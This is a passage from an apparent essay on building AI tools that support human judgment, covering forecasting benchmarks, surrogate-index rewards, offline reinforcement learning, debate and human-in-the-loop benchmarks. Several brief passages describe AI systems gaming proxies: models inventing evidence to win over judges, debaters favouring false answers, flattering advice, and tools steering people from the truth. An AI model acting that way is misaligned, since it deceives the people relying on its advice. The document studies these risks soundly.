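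Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. On the benchmark's index, always saying 50% scores 50, and higher is better. This "copier line" was 70.9 in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored at or below the line. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it.

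In a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 entries with the market's price on the due date, which is newer than the price the forecasters had seen. 442 entries were significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This weakens the claim that AI in general forecasts one-off events well. It does less to weaken the claim that the best AI systems match superforecasters, because the superforecasters had seen the prices too.

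Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. A bot that Metaculus built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, according to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. In the cup that ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, the Hindustan Times reported. The cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, though.

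Metaculus's other series compares bots with ten professional forecasters who have strong records, and the professionals stayed slightly ahead. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) puts their lead over a team of the ten best bots at 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, down from 20 a year before. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 50%, a 20-point lead would mean that the bots gave it about 41%, and a 1.25-point lead that they gave it 49.4%. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the lead fell to 0.26 in the summer. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that summer.

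The contests have produced fairly consistent results. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people, and nobody has shown convincingly that they are better. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete, came to a similar view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

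### Better training or better models

This progress counts against the argument for a lasting gap, but how it does so depends on its cause. If reinforcement learning on forecasts caused it, one kind of judgment improved once it had a good reward, and advice that still lacks one could remain behind. If other training caused it, skills transferred to judgment without a special reward, and models may also have become better advisers in ways nobody has measured.

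Most of the evidence about the leading systems points to general improvement in models rather than special training on forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyze the reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's description of it mentions no training on forecasts. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the bot that won the Metaculus Cup. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers after the spring contest, the ten best-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series. Some systems do include special training, such as Torchcast's, which use both its own models and commercial ones.

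Ye and colleagues offer a more controlled comparison. They took a procedure from Murphy (2026), *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, in which the model keeps a running summary of its evidence and its current probability, and applied it to GLM-4.5-Air without training the model. The procedure improved the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.671. Reinforcement learning improved it more, to 0.626, although the confidence intervals overlap. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 with the same tools and none of this training, and on FutureX, their second test, it beat the trained model by 0.497 to 0.528.

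General models probably account for most of the rise to parity, with forecasting-specific training as a useful addition. This is uncertain because developers of commercial models keep their training largely secret and may already include forecasting questions in it.

The score also helps developers even without reinforcement learning. Start-ups can run a bot on past questions, change its instructions or sources, and run it again with no memory of the first attempt. A human forecaster can't be retested this way. A developer who can see within an hour whether a change made the forecasts better will find many more improvements than one who has to guess. This supports premise 4, that effort goes where developers can measure progress. It also means that scoring may have mattered for the winning bots even though they had no special training.

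### Questions about what a decision would cause

An ordinary forecasting question might be whether bus ridership will rise, but a city council mainly needs to know how making buses free would affect ridership. The closest kind of forecasting question is a conditional one, such as "If the city makes its buses free, how will ridership change?" A program can score the answer only if the city goes ahead.

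Even the scored forecasts can mislead. Suppose that half of all cities have struggling bus systems, where ridership will fall by 10% without free buses, and half have healthy ones, where it will hold steady. Making buses free improves the change in ridership by 5 percentage points in every city. But 80% of the struggling cities try it, compared with 20% of the healthy ones. Average ridership then falls by 3% in the cities with free buses and by 2% in the others. A model that didn't know which cities were struggling would get the best score by forecasting those two numbers. A council that compared them would wrongly conclude that free buses reduce ridership.

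If the model had information on how each city's system was doing, its two forecasts would differ by the correct 5 points. In general, conditional forecasts can reveal a causal effect if they account for everything that influences both the decision and the result. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* limits its causal forecasts to cases where one person decides, the forecaster has the full context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to reverse. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and says it has validated the method. The woman's choice meets three of these conditions, but she may not think to mention her mother's operation, so the adviser would lack the full context.

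Skill at ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to conditional ones, either. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

### Replaying a simulated world

Researchers can't run the same city twice, but they can do so with a game. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modeled on Civilization, in which players build up rival societies turn by turn. The method works as follows:

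1. The researchers stop a game and give the forecaster a structured report on the current state of its world.
2. The forecaster answers questions about later turns.
3. The simulation continues, and a program scores the answers.
4. For a causal question, the researchers make a pair of worlds that differ by one intervention, and compare what happens in each.

For example, suppose that two copies of a saved game are identical except that in one of them a threatened society signs a peace treaty. If its capital falls in 30% of the continuations without the treaty and in 12% with it, the treaty lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. A program can then score a forecast of that effect directly. (These numbers are invented.)

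In the game, a researcher can observe what happens both with and without an intervention, as often as computing power allows. A developer trying to reward advice lacks this comparison, because they can't see what would have happened without the advice. Running the game also gives quick answers about the distant future, since a hundred turns may take only minutes, and it produces plenty of rare events.

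So causal forecasts can have a fast, clean reward, at least in a simulated world. A model trained on that reward might not give better causal forecasts about real cities, because Freeciv has fixed rules and a limited set of actions, and the model might learn the game instead of how to reason about causes. A comparison of how well a model forecasts events and how well it forecasts the effects of interventions may carry over better than the skill learned in the game. If a model does well on the first but poorly on the second, that would be a reason to distrust its causal forecasts elsewhere.

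### Rare and distant events

A proper score gives little guidance about rare events. In the insurance example, forecasting a 0% yearly chance of a fire has an expected Brier score only 0.000025 worse than forecasting the correct 0.5%, but only the second forecast gives a family a reason to keep its insurance. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts much more sharply, but there are still few fires to learn from.

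Greater general ability doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested models on quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. More capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible results. Findings on ordinary questions therefore may not apply to crises, where advice may matter most.

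The method of hiding answers is hard to use for distant events because the developer must already know the outcome, and the text used to build the model must not contain it. Ye and colleagues had about seven months of usable events between the release of their base model and the end of their training data. To train on five-year questions in the same way, a developer would have to either build a model without any text from the past five years or wait five years for new outcomes.

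The contests have the same limitation: the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but the Hindustan Times points out that good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Short forecasts are enough for a trader, and hedge funds are the quickest buyers, according to a start-up founder quoted in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The woman with the job offer can use short forecasts too, but to forecast her life in five years she would have to rely on a model trained and tested only on much shorter periods.

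## Building a reward from real decisions

A forecast of the woman's life in five years takes five years to score, but a developer could check how she is doing after three months and estimate the rest. Medical researchers do something similar when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumors shrink, long before they know whether patients live longer. They call this early measure a surrogate outcome.

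### Estimating a late result from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one. Their method uses two sets of data. An older set contains people's early and late results but doesn't show who received the treatment. An experiment shows who received it and how they did early on, but hasn't lasted long enough to produce late results. In the simplest version, a researcher:

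1. fits a formula to the older data that predicts the late result from the early ones;
2. measures the treatment's effect on each early result in the experiment;
3. multiplies each effect by its weight in the formula and adds them up.

Suppose the late result is satisfaction with life after five years, from 0 to 100. The early results, at three months, are how well people get on with their manager, from 0 to 10, and how many months of living costs they have saved. Records of people who changed jobs in the past give the formula

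predicted satisfaction = 40 + 3 × manager + 2 × savings.

A developer then gives an AI adviser to a random half of a new group. After three months, the advised half scores 0.4 points higher on the first measure and has saved 0.5 months more. The estimated long-term effect is 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5, or 2.2 points.

The prediction also varies less than the real outcome, because it leaves out everything that happens to people after the third month. If the standard deviation is 20 for real satisfaction and 8 for predicted satisfaction, Lehr's formula gives a sample size of about 1,300 people per group to detect the effect on real satisfaction and about 210 to detect it on predicted satisfaction.

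Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in four parts of California. They set aside the late results from Riverside and the records of who got training in the other three places, then tried to recover Riverside's nine-year effect from the remaining data. Six quarters of early data gave an estimate close to the actual effect on average employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data. This is good evidence that a long delay doesn't always rule out a quick reward. But employment in the first 18 months is an early sample of what the researchers wanted to predict, and few decisions have such a convenient early measure.

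### When early and late results disagree

The estimate is correct only if three assumptions hold. People with and without the treatment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early results must predict the late result in the same way in both datasets. And the treatment must affect the late result only through the early measures, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. In their example, surrogacy can fail because smaller school classes may raise later earnings through skills that test scores don't measure.

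In the job example, suppose the adviser also persuades more people to move away from their parents. This lowers average satisfaction after five years by 3 points but affects neither savings nor relations with managers. The true effect is 2.2 − 3 = −0.8 points, so the adviser does harm. The developer can't see this in the two datasets, because neither contains both the advice and satisfaction after five years.

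The weights can be wrong too. Cheerful people may get on better with their managers and also be more satisfied five years later, whoever manages them. If a better relationship adds 1 point instead of 3, the estimate should be 1.4. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a correction for such unmeasured causes. In the worst case, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), a change can increase users' short-term engagement but reduce how many stay in the long run.

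Online companies have a lot of experience with this problem, since they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that most of the 26 experts at a workshop on the problem thought effects rarely change from good to bad over time. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of being able to run more tests outweighs the loss of reliability.

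Reversals between short-term and long-term effects were more common when companies changed how they treated content quality. Facebook removed some penalties for low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Flattering advice is probably more like clickbait than an ordinary product change, so developers of advisers should expect more reversals than Netflix found.

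Training on an index is riskier than using one to evaluate a finished product. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between users' activity at 7 and 60 days, then sends everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity at 7 days rises, but it no longer predicts activity at 60. An adviser trained on the job index could similarly learn to tell people never to disagree with their manager. Participants generally thought an index works only for experiments of the same kind as those used to build it, and training can change the kind of advice a model gives.

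Training on an index can still work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used predicted 18-month revenue to train a policy for how a business should treat different customers. That policy improved on existing practice, but one trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement. The researchers could eventually compare their predictions with actual 18-month revenue, and Sigerson and colleagues recommend that everyone make such checks. They consider even a few long experiments immensely valuable and see no substitute for them.

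### Learning from recorded decisions

Another method starts from records of people making decisions with different kinds of help. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains on a fixed set of past cases, without trying anything on new people. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* to decide how an AI should help each person.

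Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. Daniel, for instance, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and the options are pilates, tai chi and yoga or running, dancing and rope skipping. An expert had already decided the right answers. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They had 142 people answer 33 questions each, 24 of them with a randomly chosen kind of help: none, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time.
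2. They sorted the decisions into 64 situations, based on the topic, whether the AI was right, how much the person knew, and how much the person enjoyed thinking.
3. They gave each decision a reward and estimated which kind of help worked best in each situation.
4. They tested the resulting policies on 316 new people, and then on another 964.

The reward was

*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*,

where *p* is 1 if the person chose correctly and *d* is 1 if they later answered a question on the same topic correctly without help. With *λ* at 0, the algorithm optimizes only the current decision, and with *λ* at 1 only what the person learns. The records contained about 3,400 assisted decisions, or roughly 13 for each combination of situation and help. The table shows how often people chose correctly in the larger test.

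| | People who enjoy thinking less | People who enjoy thinking more |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation every time | 67% | 69% |
| Help chosen to maximize accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| The AI's own recommendations | 73% | 73% |

Reinforcement learning on a small set of records, with each person's own decision as the reward, produced a better way of helping people. This is direct evidence that developers can train judgment support this way. The gain came mostly from holding back recommendations when the AI was wrong. The algorithm also found a use for help on request. People who got less enjoyment from thinking clicked to see the recommendation only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it to them was almost the same as giving no help.

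The weak point is that the policy was told whether the AI's recommendation was actually correct, although Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes this input as the AI's confidence. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that having this information is unrealistic. A system that had it wouldn't need the person, because there were only two options and it could recommend the other one whenever the AI was wrong. A real system would have only an estimate of its own reliability, and the gain would probably be smaller.

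Improving people's own skill was harder. In the first test, among people who get less enjoyment from thinking, those given help chosen to promote learning later scored 66% on their own, compared with 56% for those given help chosen for accuracy. But people who had received a recommendation and explanation every time scored 64%, and in the second test the policy for learning had no significant advantage over any other. Buçinca and colleagues point out that researchers know of few kinds of help that teach people anything, so the algorithm had few such options to choose from.

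Offline learning in general can't determine the value of help that the records don't contain. That is manageable with four kinds of help, but a language model could give the woman an enormous number of answers, and hardly any would match advice in the records. Ordinary records are also less informative than these because chance doesn't usually decide who gets which help. If doctors consult an AI mainly about difficult patients, the records will make its help look harmful, just as free buses looked harmful when struggling cities were more likely to adopt them.

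### Rewarding a person for reaching the truth

The exercise questions had an answer that the researchers knew and the participants didn't. A developer can use the same arrangement to train the content of advice. Suppose a person reads the accounts of a real company from ten years ago, without its name, and estimates the chance that it survived for another three years. A model then discusses the accounts with them, and they give a second estimate. The reward is the reduction in their Brier score:

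*r* = (*p*₁ − *y*)² − (*p*₂ − *y*)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two estimates and *y* is 1 if the company survived. If it did survive and the person moves from 60% to 90%, the model earns 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15. If the model talks them down to 20%, it earns 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48. The model gets no credit for what the person already knew. Such conversations would be useful practice for the woman's adviser, because her decision depends partly on whether her new employer will last.

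*What's important in AI for epistemics* suggests a similar test for finished models. People would answer questions about a subject before and after talking with an AI about related topics. If they did systematically worse afterward, there would be reason to suspect the AI of misleading them. The essay also proposes comparing how well a model persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of claims in general.

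Debate extends the idea to questions that have no answer key. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so the judge's verdict determines the whole reward. Exposing the other model's mistakes can therefore help a model win. In the experiment where trained models invented evidence about a long passage, the judges heard from only one side. An opponent who had read the passage could have told them that a quotation was made up.

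The method depends on true answers being easier to defend. If the judge picks the true side with probability *p*, a model that argues for it can expect a reward of

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

At *p* = 0.7 this is +0.4, so a model that can choose its side learns to argue for the truth. At *p* = 0.45 it is −0.1, and training favors the false side. A developer can estimate *p* by holding debates on questions with hidden answers, as long as the judge can't look them up. The developer has to keep checking during training, because *p* could fall as the models get better at arguing.

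A high *p* on questions with known answers doesn't guarantee a high *p* on other questions. *What's important in AI for epistemics* calls for experiments on which arguments, and which ways of breaking up a question, lead people to the truth where answers are hard to verify. It warns that the best procedures there may differ from those for technical questions, because the topics are vaguer and people have stronger political biases. Debaters could help the woman judge her employer's prospects, but a judge's verdict on whether she should live near her parents would mostly reflect the judge's own priorities.

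### Forethought's proposals

Forethought recommends preparing the data for such training before anyone is ready to use it. If developers will want many human judgments of what makes a decision wise, they could start collecting them now. They could also set up ways to gather data continuously, for instance by recording the internal discussions of researchers whose work they hope to automate.

A useful record of the woman's decision would have to start before she decides. It would contain her options, what she knew about each, her reasons, and her estimate of the chance that things would go well, with the results added later. If somebody interviewed her only after five years, she might remember having expected whatever happened. A collection of decisions that experts consider wise would be available sooner, but a model trained on it would learn what experts approve of, which may not be what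 works.

The other kind of data would come from self-play, in which copies of a model practice against each other. Self-play made AlphaGo superhuman at Go because the rules determine who has won. Forethought would like someone to design a similar process for reasoning, with good reason to believe that more computing would bring the model closer to the truth. Debate is an obvious candidate, but a fallible judge decides who wins. Forethought thinks the design work is worth doing early, because models may be able to improve a great deal through the right process before they can invent it.

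Forethought also expects AI to take over more of the research and engineering behind these tools. Anyone willing to spend enough on computing could then build strong versions quickly, so Forethought wants to persuade AI companies, governments and large philanthropic funders to direct some of that automated work to the tools. But automation may not speed up the collection of data from people. Suppose a tool takes two years to develop and its developers must wait five more for results. If AI makes development ten times as fast, the total falls from 7 years to 5.2, which saves less time than starting data collection two years earlier.

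### Strong tools with a slightly wrong target

Forethought thinks the two biggest risks of rapid progress are that people get locked into trusting tools that don't deserve it, and that powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing, which it calls epistemic misalignment. A shortage of ground truth may prevent developers from building a strong tool. The greater danger is that they succeed in building one anyway, but train it toward a slightly wrong target.

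For example, the first adviser raised the satisfaction predicted by the job index by 2.2 points but lowered real satisfaction by 0.8. If a more capable adviser changed people's behavior in the same ways but ten times as much, the index would rise by 22 points while real satisfaction fell by 8. Every early measurement would make the new version look far better. A five-year experiment would reveal the harm, but by then millions of people might have taken the advice.

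For some questions, there would be no such experiment. Forethought's example is deciding which digital minds, if any, are conscious, where a persuasive but mistaken tool could influence extremely important choices. If AI systems act as judges, their accuracy also has to be checked, because errors in the first judge may grow as later systems learn from it. Forethought suggests theoretical work on what accuracy means where there is no clear ground truth, and studies of how current tools fail, but says it has no clear picture of the solution. Organizations with little money could help by publishing evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

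### What money and organization can remove

Many obstacles to training tools that support human judgment exist because nobody has done the work to remove them. Others would remain even with an unlimited budget, although money can reduce some of them.

| Obstacle | What would reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| No records of decisions | Recording options, reasons and results from now on | Private facts that people don't mention |
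| No test tasks | Questions with hidden answers, written by experts | Questions that nobody can answer |
| Too few long experiments | Following some advised and unadvised people for years | A new experiment when the advice changes a lot |
| Real delay | Surrogate outcomes, old records, hindsight simulation | Waiting to learn whether the substitute was right |
| Human time per trial | Paying more people, reusing records, simulating judges | Checking simulations against real people |
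| Disputed values | Asking people what they want | Conflicts between people, or between a person's present and future wishes |

Training on people's real decisions is much more affordable when the decisions are short than when they take long deliberation. In the second exercise experiment, a typical participant took about 14 minutes to answer 33 questions, or 26 seconds each. At that speed, the 8,000 attempts in the earlier example of one training update would take people about 58 hours and cost about $580 at the experiment's rate of pay. A large AI company could afford a thousand such updates. But if each attempt took an hour of an expert's time, at $100 an hour, a single update would cost $800,000, and for many subjects there wouldn't be enough experts.

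Delay is less of an obstacle if developers start early. If they begin a five-year study in 2026 and another each year after that, they will have their first results in 2031 and new ones every year afterward. Because those results will be about advice from five-year-old models, they will be acceptable for checking a surrogate index but poor for training the newest model directly.

More money helps least with disputes about values. Athey and colleagues' method weights each early result by how well it predicts a late one, rather than by personal opinion, but somebody still has to choose the late result. The index will favor moving to the new city more if the developer chooses income after five years than if they choose how often people see their families. The developer could let the woman choose, but what she wants may change after she moves.

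## Benchmarks for decision support and what developers work on

Developers could afford tests in which they pay people to make short decisions with a model's help, but the best-known tests of language models rarely involve a person making a decision. If developers put their effort where they can measure progress (premise 4), such tests will lead them to build models that work without people.

### What a score would have to predict

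A benchmark of decision support is valid if people decide better with the models that score higher on it. Let *S*ᵢ be the score of model *i*, and let *q* be the quality of a person's decision. The benefit of the model is

*D*ᵢ = E[*q* | help from model *i*] − E[*q* | usual sources, no AI].

To validate the benchmark, researchers would randomly assign people to one of several models or to a control group, and check whether *D* rises with *S*. Suppose model A scores 50, model B scores 70, and people choose correctly 45% of the time without AI. If they choose correctly 50% of the time with A and 58% with B, the benchmark ranked the models correctly. If they choose correctly 50% of the time with either model, B's extra 20 points reflect something that didn't improve people's decisions.

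Researchers would have to repeat the check on later models, because developers may train on *S* and raise it without raising *D*. A surrogate index can fail in the same way.

### Medical benchmarks without a patient

HealthBench, which several of the rubric experiments used, is the closest thing to a standard test of advice. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. A criterion can reward a model for asking where a patient feels pain, but the test includes no patient who answers or decides whether to go to hospital.

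OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which a model answers a clinician (*InclusionMed*, 2026). About a third come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product with medical search, and 48.1 without it. Answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The Decoder, which reported these scores in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, points out that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

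OpenAI says the product should support clinicians' judgment, not replace it. But the published ranking compares the model's answers with doctors' answers, which is the comparison a hospital would want if it were considering replacing doctors. It doesn't include doctors who used the model. OpenAI also had doctors try 6,924 conversations in their everyday work, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. This test is closer to real use, but it still evaluates only the responses, not what the doctors did next.

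### A trial with members of the public

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured the medical decisions people made with and without a chatbot. With a group of doctors, they wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned some to use a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home.

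The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R). The figures are in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question. In the notation above, *D* was negative or indistinguishable from zero for models that would have scored nearly full marks on a test of diagnosis. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that models which did well on standard tests without real users faltered when people used them.

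People often left out information the chatbots needed. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, says about half the mistakes seemed to come from users. The chatbots also mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and people struggled to tell them apart, much as the weaker business owners did in Kenya.

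A developer who tracks only a model's accuracy on a test of knowledge can end up working on the step with the least room for improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people give the model enough information, the model then finds the right condition 94.9% of the time, and 60% of people pick it out of the answer. Then 0.6 × 0.949 × 0.6, or about 34%, of people would end up with the right condition. Perfect accuracy would raise this to only 36%. Asking better questions, so that 80% of people gave enough information, would raise it to about 46%.

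People in the trial may have described an invented illness differently from how they would describe their own, as Ethan Goh of Stanford told the newspaper. The models tested are also old. OpenAI says its current ones ask follow-up questions about six times as often, which should help with the missing information. But its evidence is internal data on how the models behave, and only another trial could show whether people now make better decisions.

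Newer products may not have solved the problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how models advise patients on when to seek care, cites a test of ChatGPT Health on written cases, in which no user had left anything out. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

### Simulated users as a substitute

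Replacing the participants with simulated users would make such trials much cheaper. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on a benchmark of 165 tasks for customer-service agents. Like the role-players in Suh and colleagues' study, the simulated users were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

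*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the error from using simulated users changes direction, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In the study, which had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on simulated users to choose between two models could therefore pick the wrong one, most likely for the users whom the simulator imitates badly.

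### Programming with and without a partner

Some benchmarks do include people. For *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used AI coding tools. Each participant did two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, using Claude Sonnet 4, with up to an hour per task. The tasks had vague requirements, diagrams or badly documented old code, and solutions had to pass hidden tests.

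| Who did the task | Passed all tests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% |
| AI, with a researcher fixing procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% |
| Person with AI | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% |

The last two rows show 28 successes in 90 attempts against 17, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). The AI helped with more than typing, since about half the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it proposed.

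But the researchers designed the tasks to produce both gaps. They rejected any task type that their baseline model solved more than 5% of the time, which guarantees a low score for AI alone. They also added tedious parts to make working without AI inefficient. The results show that the benchmark can detect a benefit from collaboration, but not how large that benefit is in ordinary programming.

Luo and colleagues, who tested models available in July 2025, acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and that better agents may soon do some of these tasks alone. They also released 450 fixed tasks that an agent can attempt without any people, and they hope the benchmark will help researchers develop "truly autonomous coding agents". Developers can save time by running only those 450 tasks, but the benchmark will then reward progress toward agents that no longer need a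 human partner.

### Freelance work with one round of feedback

Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, built the benchmark *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) from 322 simple jobs that clients had posted and paid for. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and graded the work of three AI agents against them. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion marked critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer could explain what was wrong with its work, and the agent tried again.

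| Agent | Completed at first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

A second attempt might sometimes have succeeded without feedback, and the comparison doesn't account for this. The freelancers also based their comments on the criteria that decided whether the job passed, so the agents learned which requirements they had missed. Ordinary clients usually can't give such precise instructions.

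The person in this benchmark helps the agent, which is the reverse of judgment support. Yi and colleagues store the comments so that researchers can later train agents on them. If that works, the agents will need less feedback. As with CentaurEval, a person takes part in the test, but researchers can use the data to remove that person from the work.

None of these benchmarks shows that people make better decisions with higher-scoring models. The Oxford trial did measure decisions, but it was a single experiment, not a test developers run on every new model.

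### The case for testing people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together and receive a joint score. Their aim is to keep human labor economically relevant. They suggest paying crowd workers to take part, running randomized trials to learn what each change to the team contributes, and keeping permanent leaderboards.

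Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar proposal and add that it would improve the models. Most benchmarks reward a confident answer. A team score would also reward a model for asking a good question, admitting it is unsure, or explaining something so its partner understands. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others showing that a more accurate model can be a worse partner, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

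One proposal is to keep testing models on their own, but to use three levels of evaluation: cheap automated tests for basic ability, simulated partners for quick comparisons, and trials with real people for systems close to release.

Developers can afford to test a finished model with people long before they can afford to use people as a source of reward in training, so cost, the most common objection, is a smaller obstacle to testing. Suppose people choose the right next step 44% of the time with one model and 49% with another. By Lehr's formula, a developer would need about 1,600 people per model to detect the difference. If each spends 20 minutes on the task, at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, the participants would cost about £13,000 in total, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. Training on the same measure would cost £32,000 for one update with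 8,000 attempts, and £32 million for a thousand updates.

Recruiting people also takes longer than running a script, and in that time a developer may have a new version to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest shared platforms and point to LMArena, a popular leaderboard based on public votes. LMArena shows that many people will take part, but they vote for the answer they prefer, which is the signal that went wrong in the GPT-4o update.

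Variation between participants makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. CentaurEval reduced this problem by having the same people work with and without AI. Differences in how well people use AI are harder to deal with, because a team may score well thanks to a skilled user. Kulveit and colleagues think measuring this skill should come early.

A trial's results may also be out of date once the next model is released, as OpenAI said of the Oxford trial. This is a bigger problem for choosing which model to use today than for validating a cheap benchmark. If trials with several old models showed that people decide better with models that ask more questions, developers could track, at almost no cost, how many questions new models ask, and run an occasional trial to confirm that the link still holds.

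Kulveit and colleagues propose a first benchmark that uses real bugs from open-source software. Developers would work on the bugs alone, with an AI's help, or by handing work to the AI and checking it later. The AI would also work alone. The benchmark would measure how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and whether their unaided programming improved afterward. These are good measures of judgment support, but the researchers chose software partly because its outcomes are relatively objective. A benchmark meant to correct the preference for checkable tasks would therefore start with a checkable task.

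### What companies show at a release

If benchmarks steer developers, the ones companies cite when announcing new models should show what developers are working toward. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, prominently featured the model's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 (a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments) and ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). OpenAI also reported a score on OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer. The Next Web (2026) lists two more benchmarks from the launch, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of scientific workflows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, about the predecessor to Opus 5.5, leads with results on Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA, which cover coding and knowledge work.

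None of these eight benchmarks appears to score a person working with the model. ARC-AGI-3 compares the model with people, and OpenAI said Astra was more efficient than the benchmark's human baseline on 96% of levels. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI stressed that the time per task had fallen from about 75 minutes to 40, which helps mainly when nobody has to follow the work step by step.

The Astra announcement mentions qualities that matter for judgment support, but as customers' opinions. A manager at Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, praised the model because it "surfaces unsupported assumptions". A manager at the trading firm Jane Street found its communication easier for developers to follow. OpenAI chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence about the model, but they show that OpenAI expects customers to value such qualities. Jane Street also mentioned its own tests of "trading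 intuition", so at least one customer has tried to measure a form of judgment.

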